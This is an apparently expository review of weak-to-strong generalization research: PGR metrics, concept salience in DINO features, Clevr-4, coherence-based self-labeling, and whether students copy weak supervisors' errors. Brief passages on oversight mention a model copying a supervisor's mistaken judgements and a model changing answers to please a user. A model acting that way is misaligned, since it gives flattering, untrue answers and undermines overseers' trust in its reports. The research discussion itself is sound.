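In the original experiment, the ViT-B/8 student gained 7.6 points and had a PGR of 42%. The imaginary student looks far more successful by PGR, even though it gained less than a third as much. If the imaginary student had reached only 58%, its PGR would have been 41%. Fine-grained tasks are prone to this problem when the features miss small details or there are few correct labels per class, because both lower the ceiling.

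A very wide gap distorts PGR in the other direction, making the same gain look smaller. On iWildCam the gap was 51 points, so a student that gained 11.9 points, as on ImageNet, would have had a PGR of just 23%. The brightness test showed this effect, with a PGR little more than half that of the clean photographs even though the student gained slightly more.

The net share of the teacher's errors that the student removes doesn't depend on the ceiling. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, this share is 26% for ImageNet, 5% for iWildCam, 3% for Camelyon17 and slightly below zero for FMoW, so the drop on specialist images is real. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, it is 11% on ImageNet and 14% on iNaturalist, which reverses the order given by PGR. However, this measure also counts errors that no student could correct with the available features. Reporting the gain and the gap alongside the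 PGR avoids most of the confusion.

### Do pretrained features miss the fine details?

A student can't learn to tell species apart if its features don't distinguish them, whatever labels it gets. The best current features seem to distinguish them well. Siméoni and colleagues trained a linear probe on DINOv3's features with correct labels and got 89.8% on iNaturalist 2021. PEcore, the best network in their comparison that had learned from images paired with text, got 87.0%. For species, then, learning without text is no longer an obvious disadvantage. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) made a broader comparison and found that neither DINOv2 nor text-trained networks had a consistent advantage in classification. DINOv2 was clearly ahead in tasks that need detail about every part of an image, such as outlining objects and estimating depth, so its features evidently retain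 plenty of detail.

These results depend on the pretraining images. Species accuracy was about 17 points lower when the DINOv3 team pretrained on unselected images, so a network pretrained on poorly chosen photographs may not have learned the details that separate species.

Specialist images can also be easier to classify than expected. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers* (2026) compared a linear probe on frozen DINOv2 features with convolutional networks at identifying diseases from photographs of rice leaves. It measured performance by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses cases of a disease or reports it wrongly. Within a single collection of photographs, the probe scored 0.721 and the convolutional networks 0.719. On a different collection, they scored 0.451 and 0.436. The general-purpose features were good enough to identify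 the diseases, but they barely reduced the drop caused by changes in how people took the photographs and how common each disease was.

That is much the same pattern as on iWildCam, where the features were excellent but the shift was damaging. But all of these probes were trained on plenty of correct labels, so they show only that the classes are decodable. The clustering of bird species described earlier suggests that some species are also salient, though birds are popular subjects and probably well represented in pretraining data.

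To isolate salience, an experiment would need two sets of classes on which the student reaches similar accuracy when trained on many correct labels, but different accuracy when trained on few. The teachers would have to be equally accurate on both sets, make similarly scattered mistakes, and label the kind of images they were trained on. None of the comparisons between ImageNet and specialist images comes close to meeting these conditions. The simplest way to meet most of them is to use the same photographs and change only what the labels mean.

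## What happens when the labels are counterintuitive or synthetic?

Using the same pictures for every labeling keeps the camera, the image quality and the amount of similar material in pretraining constant. The pictures therefore can't explain why a student gains more from one labeling than from another, and only the teachers still need to be matched.

### One set of scenes, four labelings

*No Representation Rules Them All in Category Discovery* (Vaze, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2023) introduces Clevr-4, a dataset that suits such comparisons. Each computer-generated scene contains one to ten objects that share a shape, a texture and a color. The program picks the shape, texture, color and number independently, with ten options for each. The same scenes can therefore be sorted into ten classes in four different ways, and knowing the shape doesn't help predict the color.

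Vaze and colleagues ran k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, on the features of ten pretrained networks to see which labeling best matched each network's features. K-means used no labels, and guessing would be about 10% accurate. The first three columns of numbers show some of the results. The last two come from a second experiment, in which the networks received some correct labels.

| Labeling | DINO, no labels | MAE, no labels | DINOv2, no labels | DINOv2, some labels | Small network without pretraining, some labels |
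|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 86.2% | 13.5% | 98.1% | 99.9% | 97.8% |
| Texture | 16.0% | 15.1% | 11.6% | 76.5% | 58.1% |
| Color | 11.5% | 64.7% | 11.6% | 87.4% | 96.7% |
| Count | 13.0% | 13.9% | 12.8% | 51.3% | 67.6% |

Nine of the ten networks favored shape, including CLIP and three trained on human labels. Only MAE favored color. This fits how DINO and MAE were trained. DINO's color shifts and small crops discourage reliance on color or number, while MAE is trained to reproduce colors.

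A test without labels counts even the second most salient labeling as a failure, so the near-chance scores are easy to misread. The 11.5% score for color shows that color is less salient than shape in DINO's features, but not by how much.

In the second experiment, Vaze and colleagues supplied about 2,100 correct labels, covering five of the ten classes, and retrained the networks with SimGCD. The networks then sorted about 6,300 unlabeled scenes, including scenes from the five classes without labels. DINOv2's accuracy rose from near chance to 87.4% on color and 76.5% on texture. Neither labeling is salient in its features, but a modest number of correct labels is enough to shift the network toward either.

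Counting was harder for DINOv2, which reached only 51.3%, well below the 67.6% of a small ResNet-18 trained from random weights. Vaze and colleagues conclude that pretraining can give a network biases that are hard to remove, even with further training. The two networks also differ in size and design, so pretraining may not account for the whole gap. Count can be learned from these images, since a ResNet-18 trained with labels for all ten classes scored 96.8% on count and at least 99% on everything else.

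Another pretrained network, CLIP, can do much better at counting than DINOv2 did. *GET* (2024) reports close to 99% on shape, color and count with CLIP. These results presumably came after similar training with partial labels, since plain clustering of CLIP's features gave only 12% for color and 18% for count. Texture remained harder, at 83% with SimGCD.

Something similar happens with real photographs. Vaze and colleagues clustered DINOv2's features for bird species, car models and aircraft types, then trained a network with correct labels for half of the classes. These are the accuracies on the other half:

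| Photographs | Clustering without labels | After training on the labeled half |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Cars | 31.8% | 68.9% |
| Aircraft | 19.9% | 65.1% |

Labels hardly helped with birds, whose species were already salient, but labels for some car models more than doubled accuracy on the car models that had none. The network seems to have learned from the labels which differences mattered, perhaps the design of the car rather than its color or the angle of the photograph. A weak teacher's labels could in principle do the same, but Vaze and colleagues used only correct labels. Their results show which concepts a student would learn easily and which it would need help with, but not whether it would outperform a teacher that is often wrong.

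### Which labelings can a network learn at all?

Unlike Clevr-4's four labelings, most ways of sorting a set of pictures don't make sense to people. In *Task Discovery*, Atanov, Filatov and colleagues (2022) looked for the ones that networks can learn anyway. They mainly used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and labelings that divide the pictures into two groups.

Their measure, the agreement score, requires no correct answers for new pictures. One trains two networks on the same labeling $\tau$ from different random starting points and checks how often they agree on pictures that neither has seen:

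$$\text{AS}(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{w_1, w_2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[f(x; w_1) = f(x; w_2)\big].$$

Here $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights of the two networks, $f$ is a network's answer, and the score is the average rate at which the two networks agree. If the labels are random, each network memorizes them differently and the score is close to 0.5. For labelings that people would recognize, such as five of the CIFAR-10 classes against the other five, the score is about 0.85.

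Atanov and colleagues then had a program search for other labelings with high scores. It found 32 that scored about as high as the human ones but had almost nothing in common with one another. Some seemed to depend on color, with bluish pictures of sky or water in one group and orange pictures in the other. When the search started from features of SimCLR, a self-supervised method that shifts the colors of its training images much as DINO does, the labelings looked more like the CIFAR-10 classes. The choice of distortions in pretraining can thus bring high-scoring labelings closer to human categories.

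Atanov and colleagues created synthetic labels by picking a single pixel position and checking whether each picture's green value there was above a threshold. A person looking at the two groups would see no pattern, but a network trained on these labels was 96% accurate on new pictures. It kept nearly all of that accuracy when they replaced all the other pixels with noise, and fell to 50% when they scrambled only the chosen one.

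So a labeling can be meaningless to people and still be easy for a network to learn. But these networks learned from raw pixels with 45,000 correct labels, whereas a probe can use only the information that its frozen features retain. DINO is trained with crops and color shifts, which probably remove the value of any particular pixel from its features. A student with DINO features would then fail on the green-pixel labels however good its teacher was, because the concept could not be decoded from those features. An experiment with such labels would therefore be a poor test of salience.

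In a more direct test, Atanov and colleagues trained a network only on pictures where two labelings agreed, then tested it on pictures where they differed. The network tended to follow the labeling with the higher agreement score. When the scores were close, it followed neither consistently. The rival labeling could be meaningless. For ImageNet, they used labelings produced by untrained networks with random weights. Choosing the training pictures to fit such a labeling cut accuracy on ImageNet's own classes from 59% to 29%.

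In that test, every training label was correct, but the labels still didn't determine which rule the network learned. Labels from a weak teacher are more ambiguous, so the network's bias toward some rules over others should matter at least as much. Atanov and colleagues didn't test labels from a weak teacher, and the agreement score describes networks trained from scratch, so their ranking of labelings might not hold for pretrained features.

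### When the background gives the answer away

Liu and colleagues did use weak teachers. They studied spurious correlations, cues that usually go along with the right answer but don't determine it. In the Waterbirds dataset, 95% of the training pictures show waterbirds against water or land birds against land, so a classifier can do well by looking at the background. The other 5% are atypical, such as a duck in a forest. They also used three more datasets, in which the misleading cues came from the setting behind cats and dogs, the background behind other objects, and a link between a person's age and gender.

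The teachers and students were classifiers trained on frozen features from five pretrained networks, including CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE. The share of atypical pictures could be varied separately for the teacher and the student.

When the teacher had learned from a balanced set, the student gained more as its own pictures became more balanced. If the teacher had learned from a lopsided set, the student gained on all four datasets when its pictures were equally lopsided, and gained less when they were more balanced. Liu and colleagues call this surprising because balancing the data is a standard remedy for misleading cues.

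Their theory offers an explanation. Suppose the student has plenty of weak labels, and its way of representing backgrounds has nothing in common with the teacher's. Then the part of the squared error that comes from backgrounds is proportional to

$$(\eta_{\text{test}} - \eta_{\text{teacher}})^2 \ \text{ for the teacher and } \ (\eta_{\text{student}} - \eta_{\text{teacher}})^2 \ \text{ for the student},$$

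where each $\eta$ is a share of atypical cases, in the test pictures, the teacher's training pictures or the student's. If the teacher's share is 40%, the student's 10% and the test's 50%, the two terms are 0.01 and 0.09, so backgrounds cause nine times as much error in the student as in the teacher. If the student's share is also 40%, its term is zero. The reason is that a fitted model is most reliable near the average of its training data. A student that can't represent the teacher's background features picks up only the teacher's average error for the mix of pictures it sees, and that error is smallest when the mix is the one the teacher learned from.

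Like the theory of Dong and colleagues, this one covers only errors that come from random noise in the labels the teacher was trained on, not a teacher that consistently mistakes backgrounds for birds.

Liu and colleagues also found a partial remedy for mismatched data. After ordinary weak-to-strong training, they retrained the student on only the pictures it was most confident about, using a loss that penalizes it less for disagreeing with a weak label. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose by an average of 21% (relative).

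Liu and colleagues used ordinary classes, such as waterbirds and cats, and never trained a student to learn the background instead, so their study doesn't test salience. It does show that the gain can appear or disappear while the concept stays the same. A fair comparison between two concepts therefore also has to keep the mix of images constant.

### How a language model can label its own data

The most informative experiments on text use no teacher. Wen and colleagues' algorithm, internal coherence maximization (ICM), has a model search for a set of labels in which it can predict each one from the others.

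The search begins with about eight random labels. At each step, the algorithm picks an example and gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, given all the others. If the new label contradicts an existing one, the algorithm tries the consistent combinations and keeps the best. It then recalculates the score $U$, which rises with predictability and falls with contradictions. It always keeps a change that raises $U$, and keeps one that lowers $U$ by $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where the temperature $T$ starts at 10 and slowly falls. With the settings that Wen and colleagues used, a change that lowers $U$ by five points has a 61% chance of being kept at the first step but only about a 2% chance after a thousand. Accepting such changes early helps the search recover from a bad start. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, final accuracy dropped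 only moderately.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the idea with two pairs of opposite claims about which option is more harmless. One pair compares honesty with lying, and the other compares writing correct code with cheating on its tests. Because contradictions are banned, exactly one claim in each pair must be labeled true. The search settles on "honesty is more harmless" and "correct code is more harmless" because the model can also easily predict each from the other. The result depends heavily on the word "harmless", which specifies both the concept to apply and which side of it counts as true.

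The table compares Llama 3 models finetuned on their own ICM labels with the same models finetuned on other labels. GPT-4o is an OpenAI model already trained extensively with human feedback.

| Task | ICM labels | Human or benchmark labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a math problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
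| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% |

In the third row, a single crowdworker labeled each pair of replies, while the test answers were the majority view of four people. The crowdworkers are therefore a kind of weak teacher. But we can't tell whether the model trained on their labels surpassed them unless we know how often a single crowdworker agreed with the majority.

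The blog task includes a very weak human teacher. Five annotators got 60% of the test pairs right, and their labels for 48 training pairs were 53.8% accurate. Prompting the model with those labels worked much worse than ICM. But this is a poor test of weak supervision, because 48 labels with near-chance accuracy contain almost no information.

Wen and colleagues also tried the method on a commercial model, having a pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of replies by which was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained a reward model, which scores replies, on these labels and used it to train a chat assistant. The assistant scored about as well overall as one trained in the same way from high-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on math and code. *Unsupervised Elicitation* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues) reports that in an earlier round with smaller models,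 the version without human labels beat its human-supervised counterpart.

Coherence can bring out only what a model already knows, so human labels can still help. The Sonnet reward model trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained on its own labels. Much of the difference came from two difficult test sets, where most of the reward models were close to chance but the one trained on human labels reached 66%.

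### How much of this is the labels, and how much the question?

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues investigated why ICM works. They gave the models example questions with random answers, which show the format of the task but not which answers are right. On the datasets of Wen and colleagues, this alone closed 53% to 93% of the gap between prompting with no examples and prompting with many correct ones.

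This makes ICM look less impressive as a search method, but it strengthens the case that the concepts are salient. If a model judges truth or helpfulness well after seeing random labels, it must have taken the concept from the wording of the question and needed the examples mostly to learn the task's format.

The pattern of errors matters too. Wen and colleagues made a second set of labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had randomly placed mistakes. Models prompted with the ICM labels did substantially better. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, repeated this comparison with opinion surveys and found a difference of about eight points.

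This need not contradict the theories of weak-to-strong learning, in which random mistakes are harmless because they average out, since a prompt holds too few examples for much averaging. ICM's mistakes also come from the model's own understanding of the concept, so they don't point it toward a different one, as a separate teacher's consistent mistakes might well do. A clean test of salience would hold label accuracy fixed and change the concept. Both comparisons hold accuracy fixed, but they change the pattern of errors instead.

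### Poems about the sun

In Wen and colleagues' poem test, the hidden preference was for poems that mention the sun. ICM did no better than chance because nothing in the prompt or the poems could have revealed that preference.

ICM presumably did find a coherent set of labels, based on the model's existing concept of a good poem. The result resembles DINO's score on color in Clevr-4, where the clustering program found a good grouping based on something other than color.

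Survey experiments show that unusual labelings are not a problem in themselves. The right answer to a survey question depends on whose opinion one wants, so the same questions have one labeling for each country or political party. Mahbub and colleagues named the group in the prompt and used ICM to infer its answers to some of the questions. With those as examples, a Llama model predicted a country's most common answer to new questions 71.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% when the examples were correct. For American political groups, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. But ICM brought no significant improvement for Nigeria, Russia or American independents, and it made predictions for Brazil worse. Groups that appear less in the pretraining data seem to benefit least.

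Naming the concept isn't always enough, either. When Canavan and colleagues asked about sexual explicitness in comments from a news site, nearly all the methods they tried produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better.

A weak teacher would change the poem test completely, because its labels would supply the missing information. Imagine a teacher that picks the sun poem 70% of the time and otherwise errs at random. Each of its labels then favors the sun rule over pure chance by an average of

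$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.5} \approx 0.08 \text{ nats}.$$

Even if the student began by considering the sun rule a thousand times less likely than chance, about 84 labels would be enough to offset that. A student that adopted the rule would always pick the sun poem and get every pair right, scoring 30 points above its teacher. By this estimate, a concept that no label-free method could find might produce a larger gain than any in the ImageNet experiment.

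The calculation is optimistic, since real teachers make systematic mistakes and real students don't choose between rules so neatly. Yao and colleagues cite earlier theory in which a student that didn't learn the concept in pretraining just copies the teacher's systematic errors. But a language model surely represents which poems mention the sun. It lacks only the link between that concept and the word "better", which a teacher that is right 70% of the time can provide. A student's failure without labels is therefore poor evidence that it would fail to beat its teacher.

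### The experiment nobody seems to have run

A direct test would hold the teacher's accuracy fixed, change only the concept, and compare the students' gains. No published study appears to have done this. Liu and colleagues used weak teachers but only ordinary classes. The studies with unusual labelings used correct labels or labels the model produced itself.

The test would be fairly easy to run on Clevr-4. An experimenter could take the correct labels for shape and for color, replace the same share of each with random wrong ones, and train linear probes on DINO's frozen features. If the salience argument is right, the gain should be larger for shape than for color, particularly when there are few labels. The experimenter could then repeat the test with real networks as teachers, trained to equal accuracy on both labelings, to see whether the result holds when the mistakes aren't random.

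The main difficulty is that Vaze and colleagues didn't report the ceiling for color, meaning how accurately a probe on DINO's features predicts it when trained on plenty of correct labels. If that ceiling is low, a small gain by the student would only show that the features lack the information. Count is probably unsuitable for this reason, since a probe on DINOv2 reached just 52% on the similar scenes in the TURTLE study. But if shape and color had similar ceilings and equally good teachers, and the student gained as much on color as on shape, the first premise of the salience argument would be in serious doubt.

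## What if the supervisor's own judgement is easier to learn than the truth?

If a student gained as much on color as on shape, the result would fit a rival explanation, in which students beat their teachers because they can't copy the teachers' mistakes. Concept salience would then matter much less.

AlexNet's students may have had this advantage, since a probe on DINO's features probably can't express many of AlexNet's mistakes. A language model with a human supervisor may not, because its pretraining text is full of people's judgements, including mistaken ones. It may find it at least as easy to learn what a person would say as to learn what is true. Burns and colleagues call this difference imitation saliency. They list it alongside pretraining leakage as one of the main differences between their experiments and the real problem, and they warn that it may have inflated their results.

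Much of the theory also depends on the student having some advantage that keeps it from learning the teacher's errors. Zeinalpour and Najafi list three from earlier work: greater capacity, heavier or different regularization, and early stopping.

The ImageNet results fit both explanations. ResNet-50, a convolutional network like AlexNet, gained less than the vision transformer. That could be because the classes are less salient in its features, or because networks of similar design make similar mistakes. Burns and colleagues did not report how often the students repeated AlexNet's errors. The accuracies show only that the ViT-B/8 student corrected at least 18% of them.

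### Do students copy their teachers' mistakes?

On language tasks, Burns and colleagues measured copying more directly. A student that learned the truth perfectly on a yes-or-no task would agree with its teacher as often as the teacher is right. If the teacher is right 70% of the time but the student agrees with it 80% of the time, the student must be repeating at least a third of the teacher's mistakes. In the experiments, agreement was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy, so the students were copying some errors.

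Another sign of copying is that the student's true accuracy fell during training, mainly when the student was much stronger than its teacher. Stopping training when true accuracy peaked, which requires correct answers to detect, raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points on language tasks and 5 on predicting human preferences.

However, larger students repeated fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. This fits earlier findings that networks find it surprisingly hard to reproduce each other's predictions. The result is encouraging only if human errors are equally hard to reproduce. They may not be, because these students had not been pretrained specifically to imitate small models.

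The team also developed the confidence loss, a training method that discourages copying. It splits the student's training target between the teacher's label and the student's current best guess, and gives the student's guess more weight as training gets under way. This rewards the student for being confident even when it contradicts the teacher.

The confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and the largest student. It also made students agree with their teachers less often, mostly on examples where the teacher was wrong. For smaller students, whose own guesses were presumably less reliable, the confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training.

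### What happens when only the mistakes change?

Burns and colleagues also ran several experiments that kept the task the same and varied the teacher's errors. One used the features that a mid-sized language model computes for SciQ's science questions. The teacher was a probe on some of these features, and the student was a probe on all of them. The student could therefore reproduce the teacher exactly by giving the extra features zero weight.

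The student improved very little on its teacher, and agreed with it far more often than the teacher was right. The experimenters then took the correct labels and flipped some at random until they were only as accurate as the teacher's. A student trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels. In a third version, they added random errors to the labels of a teacher that used 300 features. The student recovered roughly that teacher's original accuracy, which suggests that it filtered out the random errors but kept the teacher's own mistakes.

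The questions and the student's features were the same each time, so the truth was equally salient. Its salience alone can't explain why one student gained so much more than another from equally accurate labels.

Another experiment, on several language tasks, kept the number of label errors fixed but placed them on the longest prompts, the shortest prompts, or random prompts. Students learned to reproduce errors on the longest prompts much faster than they learned a real teacher's errors, whereas with random errors they often kept improving throughout training.

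To reproduce the long-prompt errors on yes-or-no questions, a student has to work out the right answer and then give the opposite one. Poor accuracy on these questions therefore doesn't mean that the student couldn't find the right answer.

The most extreme test made copying trivial. The experimenters added a sentence to every prompt stating the teacher's label, such as "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" The average PGR fell almost to zero:

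| Training method | Original prompts | Prompts that state the teacher's label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 |
| With the confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 |

The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but the average of 0.046 has an uncertainty of 0.108, so it is not clearly above zero. A likely reason is that the student's best guess soon matches the label in the prompt, and the confidence loss then reinforces the copying.

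Human supervisors don't usually write their judgement into the question, so a real student would have to predict it. The test shows what could happen if a student predicted it almost perfectly. Stated opinions also misled most of the label-free methods that Canavan and colleagues tested, even though those methods had no teacher's labels to imitate.

### Is the student supposed to copy?

The student is trained to predict the teacher's labels, so it can outperform the teacher only by partly failing at that task. With unlimited labels and enough capacity, it would probably learn to match the teacher's labels eventually.

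A student can be more capable than its teacher and still be unable to imitate it. Suppose a teacher grades each essay by either a strict or a lenient rule, chosen at random. A student that has learned both rules can't match the grades with either one alone. To imitate the teacher well, it would also have to model how the teacher switches between them. A student may therefore need to be far more capable than its teacher before copying becomes easy, and gains that grow with the student's size at first could later shrink.

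One proposed remedy is to limit the total influence of the teacher's labels. For example, if each label counted half as much as the one before, even infinitely many labels would have no more influence than two full-weight labels, though a practical scheme would reduce the weights much more slowly. With such a limit, the student would keep any advantage that pretraining had given the truth, but also any advantage it had given the wrong concept, such as political leaning when the question is about factual correctness.

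### Do students gain more from teachers unlike themselves?

If copying is the problem, a student should gain more from a teacher whose mistakes differ from its own. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, with four small language models as teachers and three larger ones as students. They trained all 12 pairs on 15 language tasks, using the confidence loss.

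Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the study's measure of similarity corrects for this:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models agree, taking their probabilities into account, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree 82% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated. If they actually agree 91% of the time, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5.

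Similarity before training had a correlation of −0.85 with the student's gain, so students gained more from less similar teachers. When Goel and colleagues controlled for the difference in accuracy between teacher and student, the correlation weakened to −0.35, which means similarity accounts for about 12% of the remaining variation. They note that they haven't shown that similarity causes smaller gains, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without making it less capable.

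Dong and colleagues' theory predicts the same pattern, because a student inherits the teacher's errors where their features overlap. But a teacher that differs from its student may also have knowledge that the student lacks. To separate these effects, Goel and colleagues trained a copy of each student on correct labels and compared it with the teacher, question by question. On the questions that the teacher got wrong and this copy got right, the weak-to-strong student was correct 71.9% of the time. We would expect this if the teacher's labels bring out knowledge that the student already has.

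The student correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the teacher got right and the copy got wrong. Goel and colleagues attribute this to complementary knowledge, which the teacher passes on to the student. Some of it may be chance, since a second copy trained on correct labels would presumably also get some of those questions right.

If students can learn from answers that only the teacher gets right, the usual ceiling is too low. On average, the teachers scored 79.2%, the trained students 82.5% and the usual ceiling models 86.3%. Counting every question that either the teacher or the ceiling model got right raises the ceiling to 89.2%. The PGR calculated from these averages then falls from 46% to 33%.

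Similarity between models' mistakes may become a bigger obstacle as models improve. Across 130 language models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different developers. This doesn't contradict the finding that larger students copy less, because Goel and colleagues compared models of similar ability rather than strong models with much weaker teachers.

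### How do the two explanations fit together?

How hard a teacher's errors are to copy can't explain every result either. In Wen and colleagues' sun-poem test, the model failed even though it had no teacher's errors to copy. The early Pythia snapshots also failed to beat their teachers, though these barely trained models were probably not especially good at imitation.

In chess, larger students agreed less with their teachers' moves, but they also recovered a smaller share of the performance gap. Some students with very weak teachers did worse than the same model with no chess finetuning. A student that avoids the teacher's wrong answer to a yes-or-no question is automatically right, but in chess it still has to find the best move, and on ImageNet it has to choose among 999 other classes. To do well on ImageNet, a student therefore has to avoid AlexNet's mistakes and also have features that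 point toward the right class.

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, combine the two explanations in one formula. They compare a student trained on weak labels with the same model trained on correct ones. The average squared difference between their answers is approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\left\|P_s\,(I-P_w)\,y\right\|^2,$$

where $y$ is the list of $n$ correct labels, $P_w$ keeps the part of it that the teacher's main features can express, and $P_s$ keeps the part that the student's main features can express. The expression $(I-P_w)y$ is what the teacher misses, and applying $P_s$ gives the portion of this error that the student will copy.

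In their example, the teacher's main feature is a mixture of the truth and unrelated noise, and the student's main feature is the truth itself. When the mixture is 60% truth, the teacher's squared error is 0.4, of which 0.24 comes from the noise and 0.16 from the teacher giving answers that are too small. The student has no main feature for the noise, so it copies only the 0.16. If the noise had been as prominent in the student's features as the truth, the student would have copied the full 0.4. For a language model, the equivalent of that noise might be a common human misconception.

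Xue and colleagues tested the theory with 150 small networks as teachers on chemistry tasks, and with dozens of language models on text. A measure based on $P_s(I-P_w)$, which needs no correct labels, correlated strongly with the students' errors. But each experiment kept the student fixed and varied the teachers, so the results show that the teacher's features matter and provide less evidence about the salience of different concepts.

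Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a formula for the gain itself. For a student that can use all its features freely, it is

$$\text{gain} = \|Qe\|^2 - A.$$

Here $Qe$ is the part of the teacher's error that the student's features cannot express, so it reflects how hard the teacher is to copy. $A$ is the error that the student would make even with correct labels, which reflects how well the features capture the truth. In one of the paper's examples, two sets of teachers have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

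In that formula, a feature either can or can't express something, so $A$ measures decodability rather than salience. Salience matters when training penalizes large weights, a case that Li and Cai also cover. Suppose the student's features carry the truth with strength $a$ and the teacher's errors with strength $b$, and let $r$ be the size of the penalty. The student then learns a fraction $a/(a+r)$ of the truth and copies a fraction $b/(b+r)$ of the errors. If the teacher's error is 0.4, and always answering zero would give an error of 1, the student's error is

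$$\left(\frac{r}{a+r}\right)^2 + 0.4\left(\frac{b}{b+r}\right)^2.$$

This assumes unlimited labels and errors unrelated to the truth. The table gives the lowest error that any penalty can achieve.

| Strength of the truth compared with the errors | Student's error (teacher's is 0.40) |
|---|---|
| 16 times as strong | 0.05 |
| 4 times as strong | 0.14 |
| Equally strong | 0.29 |
| One-sixteenth as strong | 0.40 |

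The outcome depends on relative salience, meaning how salient the truth is compared with the teacher's errors, much as the earlier Bayesian example depended on the truth's head start over the teacher's rule. Making both the truth and the errors ten times weaker changes nothing if the penalty also becomes ten times smaller. When the two are equally salient, the student gives smaller versions of the teacher's answers, which lowers its squared error but would not change any yes-or-no answer.

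Absolute salience still matters in practice, because a weakly represented concept needs more labels and choosing the best penalty requires some correct answers. But the first premise of the salience argument, that a student's gain depends on how salient the concept is, should also account for how salient the teacher's errors are. ImageNet is close to the most favorable case, because its classes are highly salient in DINO's features and AlexNet's mistakes probably are not.

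### How well can models predict human judgement?

For honesty, the comparison is between the truth and what a human supervisor believes. Some recent experiments on how well programs can imitate people have had mixed results. *TellOnce* (2026) tested a simulated user on 790 moments from five AI researchers' work with AI agents. The researcher had corrected the agent in 357 of these. The simulator predicted the corrections well, with an F1 score of 0.906 out of 1, and it stayed silent in 94% of the cases where the researcher had not objected. But when the researcher had made a correction, the simulator's feedback matched their underlying preference only 67% of the time.

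Specific mistakes may be harder to predict. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) compared simulated students with real ones at points where the real student had made an error. Most of the simulated replies did not contain the same error. A model in weak-to-strong training would have an easier job, since it sees many of its supervisor's labels and predicts only a label, not a whole reply. These experiments also didn't test how easily the same models find the truth, so they can't show whether the truth is more salient than a person's mistakes.

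Without correct answers, it can be impossible to tell whether a student has corrected its supervisor's errors or added its own. Li and Cai construct two situations with the same inputs, teachers and students, where only the truth differs. In one, a student's squared error is 1 higher than its teacher's, and in the other it is 3 lower. Distinguishing them requires correct labels, because no amount of unlabeled data is enough. In one set of simulations, about 100 correct labels were enough to tell a gain from a loss 90% of the time, though on the hardest tasks people may be unable to supply even that many.

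## Is truth a salient concept in language models?

When people can't supply many correct labels, the outcome of weak-to-strong training depends heavily on which concepts are already salient in the student's features. The hope is that truth is among the most salient.

Honesty differs from truth because it depends on whether a model reports what it believes. A model that repeats a misconception from its training text is honest but wrong, while one that changes its answer to please a user is dishonest even if the user turns out to be right. Testing honesty therefore requires knowing what the model believes, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that nobody has a well-defined procedure for establishing that.

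### Why might truth come naturally to a model?

The optimistic argument is that language models learn to predict the next word, and accurate text usually stays accurate, so a model that represents whether a passage is true should predict better. Burns and colleagues also argue that if a model can write a complicated program, it should represent whether the program does what the user asked.

Their alignment plan relies on the untested assumption that a concept such as honesty will be natural enough to a future model for people to elicit. The concept also has to extend to questions no human can answer, in a way that people would endorse if they understood everything the model understands.

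Burns and colleagues also cite Wentworth's *Alignment by Default* (2020), which gives a reason why networks might share some human concepts. These concepts, which Wentworth calls natural abstractions, summarize only the information about a thing that matters far away from it. Noise makes the exact positions of a tree's molecules useless for predicting anything distant, so a network with limited capacity does better to represent "tree" than the molecules. Researchers have indeed found networks in which a single neuron or direction responds to trees.

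Wentworth gives a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction also end up with a simple representation of human values. Even if they do, Wentworth gives only a 10% to 20% chance that training on human feedback would lead the network to use that representation. The feedback would have to be accurate enough to indicate those values, but too noisy for the network to learn how people produced it. The imitation problem arises here too, because a student that can model its supervisor has less need of the intended concept.

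Truth differs from a visual category such as "tree" because two true sentences may have nothing in common except that they are true, while photographs of trees look alike. Experiments are needed to find out whether networks represent truth in a simple way.

### Can a probe read truth from the features?

The best-known evidence comes from Marks and Tegmark, who trained linear probes on a language model's features for simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." True and false statements separated along a single direction, and the probes also worked on other topics and sentence structures. Later work has found limits to these results.

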